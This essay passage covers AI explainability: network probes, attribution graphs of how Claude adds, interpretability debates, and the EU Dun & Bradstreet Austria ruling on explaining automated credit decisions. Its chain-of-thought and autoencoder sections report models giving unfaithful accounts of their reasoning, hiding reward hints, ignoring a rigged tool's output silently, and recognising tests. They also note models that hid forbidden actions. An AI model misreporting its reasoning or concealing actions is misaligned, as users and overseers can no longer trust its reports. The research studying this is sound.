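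Readouts also have a weakness, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out. If several descriptions of the state can be read from the network, the readout can't show which one the network relies on. Their probe tests this reliance directly, but on a new task and in an altered version of the network.

Which result matters more depends on what someone wants to do. A physicist who plans to fine-tune the transformer on forces should take the probe's failure seriously, whatever the original network contained. Someone who wants to know how it forecasts orbits needs a different experiment, such as doubling the variable that seems to represent the force and checking whether the predicted path bends as it should under Newton's law.

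Both the probe and the readouts require researchers to decide in advance which principle to look for, a limitation that Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both acknowledge. A negative result is evidence that the network lacks that principle, but the network may have another one that nobody has thought of.

### What scientists can learn from a network that predicts

Even a network that contains the right law might not help anyone understand the planets. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks when scientists who use a network to predict an event also understand why it happens. Beisbart requires that the network contain an explanation, such as a law or a cause, that is correct at least in its main points. The scientists must also accept the explanation for good reasons and be able to work with it, for example by inferring what would happen if the conditions were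 slightly different.

Scientists who have only trained and run a network usually can't tell whether it meets the first condition. They know that the planets move as the network's function predicts, but that function is not a law they can state. Ordinary computer simulations can be just as hard to follow in detail, but their programmers put in known equations, so scientists know that the simulation contains the explanation.

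Beisbart adds that a network must use the explanatory variables to make its predictions, not just contain them. Even an accurate readout of the force from the orbit transformer would therefore not be enough.

One orbit network seems to be an exception, because symbolic regression recovered Newton's law of gravity from it. Lemos and colleagues trained it on observations of the solar system, but they had also designed it around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The transformer that was given only two positions is a milder case, because its designers used their knowledge of Newton's equations to choose that number.

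This is a demanding standard, and Beisbart accepts that networks can contribute to understanding in other ways. Scientists can run a model many times with different inputs to see which ones make a difference. In one study, a model of the Earth's temperature reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences on the climate. That model was not a neural network, but the same method would work with one.

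The method can identify a cause without explaining how the cause works. As in the pneumonia records, an input may also make a difference only because it is correlated with a cause missing from the data. To rule this out, scientists must already know a good deal about the right explanation.

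## How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

We can ask a chatbot how it reached an answer, which we couldn't do with the orbit transformer. The reply is usually fluent and sensible, but it may not be faithful to what the model did. Addition is a convenient test because people know the right answers and the method that schools teach. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, added 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had done so, its answer didn't match what they had found.

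### Building an attribution graph

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token to another. Its other layers, called MLPs, use neurons to process the information at each token. A list of the active neurons would not explain much, because many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things.

Attribution graphs are a way around this problem. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

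1. Train a replacement for the MLP layers that produces nearly the same activity from more readable parts, called features. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with only a few active at a time.
2. Label the features by reading passages of text in which they are active.
3. Run the replacement on one prompt. Copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add an error term wherever the replacement's activity differs from the original's.
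4. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. Draw the features as points and the influences as links.
5. Remove the weak links and group related features by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The replacement model is a surrogate, like the trees that Trepan extracted, but it imitates the model's internal activity as well as its output. The graph is still only a hypothesis about Claude until the last step.

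When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California.

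Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. When the researchers change a feature, they hold activity in earlier layers fixed, so some of the effects are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. In simplified form, they were:

- **Rough size:** add something near 57 → about 36 plus about 60 → the sum is near 92
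- **Last digit:** add a number ending in 9 → 6 and 9 → the sum ends in 5

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the paths together give the right answer even though the first is off by three.

The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" works like an entry in a table that Claude has memorized. This method is compact because the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 have only 55 different pairs of last digits. However, the rough estimate has to fall within five of the right answer, which gets harder as the numbers grow, while the school method works for numbers of any length.

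When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a good justification, because it proves that 95 is correct. It is also partly accurate, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contained no carrying and no separate sum of the tens. The researchers repeated the analysis within this conversation and found the same features behind the 95.

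Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, where people carry the one. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to make its answers more accurate, and nothing required its explanation to match the method it used.

An experiment could also distinguish the two accounts. Suppose researchers replaced the "6 and 9" features with "1 and 2" features. If Claude carried, the answer should become 83, because 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry. If it combined a rough size with a last digit, the answer should be 93, the closest number to 92 that ends in 3.

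Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 and 9" features were also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers ran a similar swap on the citation, replacing the "6 and 9" features with "9 and 9" features, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

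A heat map of that citation might have highlighted the 36, but few readers would have guessed from it that Claude was adding. The graph connected sums, observation times and publication dates through one internal step. That makes it a much deeper explanation by Woodward's measure, which is the range of what-if questions an explanation can answer. The graph did not show how Claude recognizes that a citation requires addition.

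### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also simplified the graphs by hand, so another team might have grouped the features differently.

Some gaps come from the method. It copies the model's attention patterns, so the graph can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. The error terms have no readable meaning. A missing step can also be ambiguous. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems. In the others, Claude might not have planned ahead, or the replacement model might have had no feature for the word Claude planned.

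These limits only slightly weaken the result for 36 + 59, since the swap in the citation changed the output as predicted. But they make it risky to assume that Claude adds the same way everywhere, or that other models add this way too.

### One principle or many heuristics

The small networks trained on modular addition used waves and trigonometric identities, and some researchers have found similar structure in language models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model divided the work in a way that resembles Claude's two paths. Its MLP layers mainly used long waves to approximate the size of the answer, while its attention layers mainly used short waves for properties such as whether the answer was odd or even.

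Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have between six and eight billion weights. They found that the models represented numbers on a kind of helix. One part of the representation rises steadily with the number, and the rest goes round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 sit, and 36 + 59 is 95.

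Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, although they also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were enough to explain most of the models' performance on arithmetic. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made the answers that fit the pattern more likely. No neuron computed the sum, and the models got the right answer because many neurons each made it slightly more likely. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and found that it was already the main source of Pythia's accuracy early in training.

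The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a heuristic, but ten such neurons, one for each final digit, can together represent a position on a dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark described individual neurons in terms of the helix, but could not determine exactly which trigonometric operations turned the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

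The difference matters for predicting mistakes. A single trigonometric rule should work about equally well for every pair of last digits. A model that uses a bag of heuristics might be reliable on 36 + 59 but much worse on a sum that few of its heuristics cover. For now, "rough size plus last digit" is probably the best short description of how several language models add small numbers. It is a real generalization, but a looser one than the formulas for the small networks.

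### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Claude described the carrying only after it had answered, so the description could not have affected its answer of 95. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can help produce the answer, since a model that has written "carry 1" can use it in the next line, but they can also be rationalizations.

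*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes examples where Claude's written steps matched its computation and examples where they didn't. The news article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* summarizes them. On an easier problem, Claude's steps matched the attribution graph. On a harder one, a user supplied an expected answer and asked Claude to check it. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's answer. When the user gave no expected answer, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

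Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

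This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the cause themselves and didn't need to interpret anything inside the model. The main limitation is that the models could often answer these questions without writing out any steps. On problems too hard to solve that way, the written steps may have to contain more of the real reasoning.

A newer model failed a similar test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

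Training could make written reasoning even less informative. For example, if a developer penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also cites an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought may therefore reveal less about these models' answers than it did for earlier models.

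### Turning internal activity into text

A written explanation is easy to read but may have little to do with the computation. An attribution graph is closer to the computation, but only trained researchers can read it. Some recent tools are meant to be both readable and close to the computation. They translate a model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces between its layers, into ordinary language.

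An earlier tool of this kind, *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer questions about activations, using examples paired with questions and answers. That approach needs examples for which researchers already know what an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to do without them. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model that it explains:

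1. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Its attempt is ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

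Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Before the main training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that hides information in the choice of words or the order of the points. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

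The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. In one couplet, a man grabs a carrot, and Claude usually ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into numbers. They then added the difference between the two sets of numbers to Claude's activity. The new line ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the results were odd.

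In the test with odd numbers, they similarly changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. This is the better evidence, because the edit contained no odd numbers that could have carried over into the answer.

In another case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and had gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this. It contained features for "ends with 91" from the original problem and "ends in 92" from the tool's result, and the "91" features influenced the answer more.

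The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took these mentions as a sign that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

The descriptions often contain false claims. For the carrot couplet, one quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Claims about a text's general theme and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. A reader can check names and quotations against the text, but a false claim about what the model was working out is much harder to catch.

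For some claims, researchers can only test whether the descriptions change as they should. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated Claude recognized a test on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. These differences are what one would expect if the descriptions tracked something real, but they don't show that any single description is accurate.

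The tools have already helped find hidden causes. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a secret motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor without access to the relevant training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. Anthropic notes that the method takes a lot of computation, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

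An NLA's description is as easy to read as Claude's story about carrying the one, but it is deeper than an ordinary self-explanation because it is based on internal activity, and researchers can edit it and test the result. It is less deep than a successful attribution graph because it describes what one layer contains but not the steps that produced it. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so it has learned from the same textbooks. Given an activation from the middle of a sum, it might write about carrying because that is how people usually describe addition. Researchers would still need a graph or an intervention to find out whether Claude actually carried.

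### Full understanding or useful tools

The graphs took a lot of work and still left out most of the model, and research teams disagree about how much further to go. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the most ambitious hope as reading a network like a computer program, with an explanation that holds in every context. One obstacle is that the weights can contain strong connections between parts that are never active together. Someone reading the weights directly might think such a connection is important, although it does nothing useful.

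In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argued for choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks. Neel Nanda had also led the study that found waves in the adding network, so he knew how well the ambitious approach could work on a small scale.

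The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's attempt to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave as if it were not being tested. The paper points out that a simple method, adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better than more complex ones. A team that judges its methods only by how much they seem to explain may never discover that a simpler one would have worked.

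Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the full goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism helps researchers decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Gao also argues that future models may be very different from today's, and that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of keeping it working or noticing when it is about to fail.

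The addition example gives some support to both positions. A company that only wanted Claude to add correctly could test it on all 10,000 sums without needing a graph. But correct answers alone, however many, could not have shown that Claude's account of carrying was wrong. DeepMind's position allows studying mechanisms when a task calls for it, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to study them before anyone knows how the findings will be used.

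In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that full understanding might be closer than most researchers thought. Researchers had built replacement models because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the early evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape they share.

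Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from decisions about what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Someone who watched the neuron develop could see the connection, but "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably seem unrelated to anyone who saw only those two. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages.

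In November, Anthropic published a more direct test, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron added "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

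But readable neurons don't necessarily make an explanation short. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons one model needed for each token. In the parts of the model they tested, they switched off all but the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

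In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, allowing the same rise in loss in every model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number needed grew about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Even if every neuron has a clear label, someone who wants to explain one word from a large model may have to combine thousands of labels.

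Other critics were less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. The same report cites a much lower estimate from Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, who put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. That figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the whole network uses it. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the features in an attribution graph can have clear labels while the graph as a whole remains baffling.

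Readable neurons may be useful well before anyone has a complete account. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. The DeepMind team had asked for comparisons of this kind.

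Anthropic's own team has moved in the same direction. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team's main goal used to be a full account of how networks work, and that it now prioritizes research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. The team also has more urgent work, because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

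With this choice, useful tools may give people too much confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models are already based on tools that translate activations, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

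## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: how deep an explanation European law requires

Unlike Anthropic's researchers, who can look inside the models they explain, a customer whom a company turns down usually learns only what the company chooses or has to disclose. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

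### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at the score.

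The explanation also seemed false. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that later heard the case, CK had a particularly good credit rating in the company's information, although the operator had turned her down because of a bad one.

Even after losing, the company disclosed nothing more. The city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had done enough, and CK appealed to the Vienna court. To work out exactly what the company owed her, the court appointed a university professor as an expert. The professor's list included:

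- the data about CK that the company had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that combined the factors into a score
- the number that CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different people receive the same number, and where the next higher and lower numbers begin

An invented score shows why "equal weighting" told CK so little. Suppose a customer receives a number from 0 to 100 for each of three factors, the score is the average, and the pass mark is 65:

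(age 90 + address 30 + sex 60) / 3 = 60

The factors do have equal weight, but the customer can't see that the address lowered the score most. The professor's list would show that the address received 30, and perhaps also that addresses a few streets away receive 60, which would raise the customer's overall score to 70.

The professor also wanted a way to check the company's answer. The company would have to list the people it had scored by the same method in the six months before and after CK's assessment, at least 100 in all, and document each calculation. Alternatively, the court could pick a sample of at least 25. The company would have to explain any score that did not fit its formula. This is a good test of faithfulness because it is harder to invent a formula that fits 100 people than one that fits a single person. It is similar to measuring how often one of Trepan's trees agrees with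 the network.

### Procedure and principles

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this. The judges began by comparing translations of the regulation. The Dutch version requires useful information, the Romanian relevant information and the Spanish significant information. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech refers to procedure and the Polish to principles. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because without one people could not effectively contest a decision.

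The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, so a bank that used star signs could not satisfy them with a letter about repayments. The judgment probably doesn't also require a justification, although the word "principles" suggests one. It cites official guidelines that tell companies to explain the rationale behind a decision *or* the criteria they relied on. A company could apparently state that it considers addresses without explaining why an address is relevant to whether someone will pay a phone bill.

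The judgment also refers to a right to an explanation of how the "mechanism" of a decision functions, though not a mechanistic explanation of a model's internal variables. At a minimum, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, however complicated the processing was. A list of inputs is about as shallow as an explanation can be. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used the data, but the press release is not binding.

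The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much a change in the data would have changed the result. This is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. In the invented example, the company could tell the customer that an address worth 45 points would have been enough, which is true and easy to understand.

Merely sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's ranking is the reverse of Woodward's, which treats a formula as a deeper explanation than a counterfactual. But the judges were concerned with what an ordinary person could use. They did not forbid companies to supply a formula along with a plain explanation.

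If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges ruled that the GDPR does not allow this. The authority or court may therefore see the whole formula while the person sees only a short explanation.

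The judges did not grant CK the professor's list of other people's scores. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can check that it is true. The judges replied that the company had to explain the assessment it had actually made, including why that assessment differed from the good score the company had reported, but did not have to give CK the means to test the explanation.

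### After the judgment

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so the Vienna court still had to decide what the company had to tell CK. Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the trade association for financial services that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation had to address the individual's case. It also pointed out that companies could face fines.

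In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court limited who can use the right to an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had held that the credit agency owed him an explanation. The agency objected that it should not owe one merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The highest court overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had used the score to make a particular decision about him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). CK would meet this requirement, since the operator turned her down. But the right does not let people discover a bad rule before it affects them.

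Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Neither phrase clearly requires a justification for the system's criteria. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions in which a human took part. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, which in CK's case would be the phone operator.

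The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it may have little practical effect before then.

American lenders have had a more specific duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. However, the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The result is a very shallow explanation, a feature attribution without the numbers. Still, the customer in the invented example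 would have learned from it that the address was a problem, which "equal weighting" did not reveal.

In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) doubt that explanation tools can do what lawmakers expect. Having to give reasons can make a human official decide more carefully, because the official must answer to other people, but this pressure doesn't affect a model. They worry that a model's explanations will mainly increase the system's authority, whether or not that authority is deserved.

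### Reasons like those people give each other

The philosopher John Zerilli is more optimistic about simple explanations. When a city council bans tall buildings, people want to know its reasons, such as that it wanted to protect local recreation areas and believed the ban would do so. They don't ask for scans of the members' brains. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that the same kind of explanation is often enough to assess whether a model's decision is justified. The human brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network, so we need a special reason to hold machines to a stricter standard than humans in the same job.

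In Zerilli's account, such an explanation must be short enough to understand and must help people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as if it knew the rules and wanted to win. For a model that advises on parole, the equivalent of a belief might be "anyone over 21 whose offence is more serious than level 8 is high-risk". Someone who knows this rule can predict many of the model's answers and object if the rule is unfair.

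Zerilli cites research on a tool that American authorities used to predict reoffending. The tool had 137 variables, but the researchers could predict its scores from as few as two, age and the number of previous convictions. The wolf classifier also supports this view, since people could reject its reliance on snow without knowing anything about its neurons.

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation:

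- The short explanation may not predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- The system may be so simple that its output hardly resembles a decision.
- It may rely on a baffling correlation, such as the one between asthma and surviving pneumonia.
- Engineers may need to repair or improve the system.

In the asthma example, learning the justification, or that there isn't one, matters more than learning the mechanism. Zerilli adds that sometimes nobody knows why a correlation holds, and that dismissing it for that reason alone would be rash.

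The explanation CK received fails Zerilli's own test. It was short, but anyone who believed it would have predicted that she would get the contract. Zerilli thinks people can assume good faith because models of this kind have no hidden motives. But companies write the explanations, and they may have reasons to hide things, so the professor's 100 comparison cases matter more than Zerilli's argument suggests.

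Zerilli and the Court of Justice also disagree about faithfulness. Suppose a model uses criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race, and an explanation cites race instead. Zerilli considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately, much as some philosophers defend heat maps as useful idealizations. But the explanation would not describe the procedure "actually applied", so it should not satisfy the GDPR.

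### Accurate or understandable

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations for ordinary users face a "Deep-Superficial Paradox". Deep explanations, meaning technical accounts of a model's workings, are faithful but too complicated for most people. Superficial ones are easy to follow but leave out too much or are simply false. They conclude that the field cannot produce explanations that are both truthful and useful.

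Some good evidence shows that simple explanations can fail. In one study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. In other research, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

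But the paradox equates incomplete explanations with inaccurate ones. "An address worth 45 points would have been enough" omits most of the invented formula but is exactly true, and the company can check it by rerunning the calculation. Afroogh and colleagues also limit their argument to post hoc explanations of complex models, excluding models that people can understand directly. The Vienna court's expert expected a simple mathematical formula. If the company used one, an accurate explanation could be quite readable. The dilemma is more serious for a large neural network, although a counterfactual for one can still be short and true.

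Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test and certify AI systems. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification could catch a scoring system that is often wrong, and perhaps one that is biased. But it would not help a customer whose file contains the wrong address. Even a perfect predictor of unpaid bills could treat men and women differently, and a customer might want to object, although Afroogh and colleagues argue that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice.

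### Correcting, contesting and detecting

To see what a customer could do with each explanation, suppose she is a woman and the invented score gives women 60 points for their sex and men 80.

| Explanation | Correct an error | Contest the rule | Detect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Equal weighting" | No | No | No |
| The data on file | Yes | Only by objecting to a factor in general | Shows that sex counts, but not in whose favour |
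| One counterfactual | Shows whether a correction would help | In part | Only if it concerns sex |
| Formula, numbers and ranges | Yes, together with the data on file | Shows the rule but not the reason for it | Yes, if the formula uses sex directly |
| Many other people's scores | No | In part | Yes, if the list includes their sex |
| Justification | No | Yes | Helps to judge whether a difference is warranted |

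The shallowest useful explanation is enough to correct an error. If the company has an old address on file, the customer only needs to see that address. The GDPR gives people access to their own data separately from any explanation of the logic behind a decision.

Contesting the rule requires more. The customer might argue that living on a certain street doesn't make anyone less likely to pay. To answer, the company would need evidence about how reliably people on that street pay their bills, and a reason to apply it to this customer. Even the professor's long list included neither. Zerilli's kind of explanation would identify the rule, but Zerilli accepts that judging the rule takes knowledge of the field, such as what prudent lending involves.

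Discrimination is the hardest to detect because the company can choose which counterfactual to give. The customer would have passed with a better address, but a man of the same age at the same address would also have passed, with a score of 66.7. The company could give only the first explanation without saying anything false. The formula and the ranges would reveal both facts, and rerunning the calculation with only the customer's sex changed would reveal the second.

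If the company removed sex from the formula, another factor could still act as a proxy for it. No one could detect this from the formula or from a counterfactual about one customer. Someone would have to compare the scores of many men and women, and 100 people might be too few to find a modest difference. A data protection authority could ask for more cases, but a customer acting alone would probably never see them.
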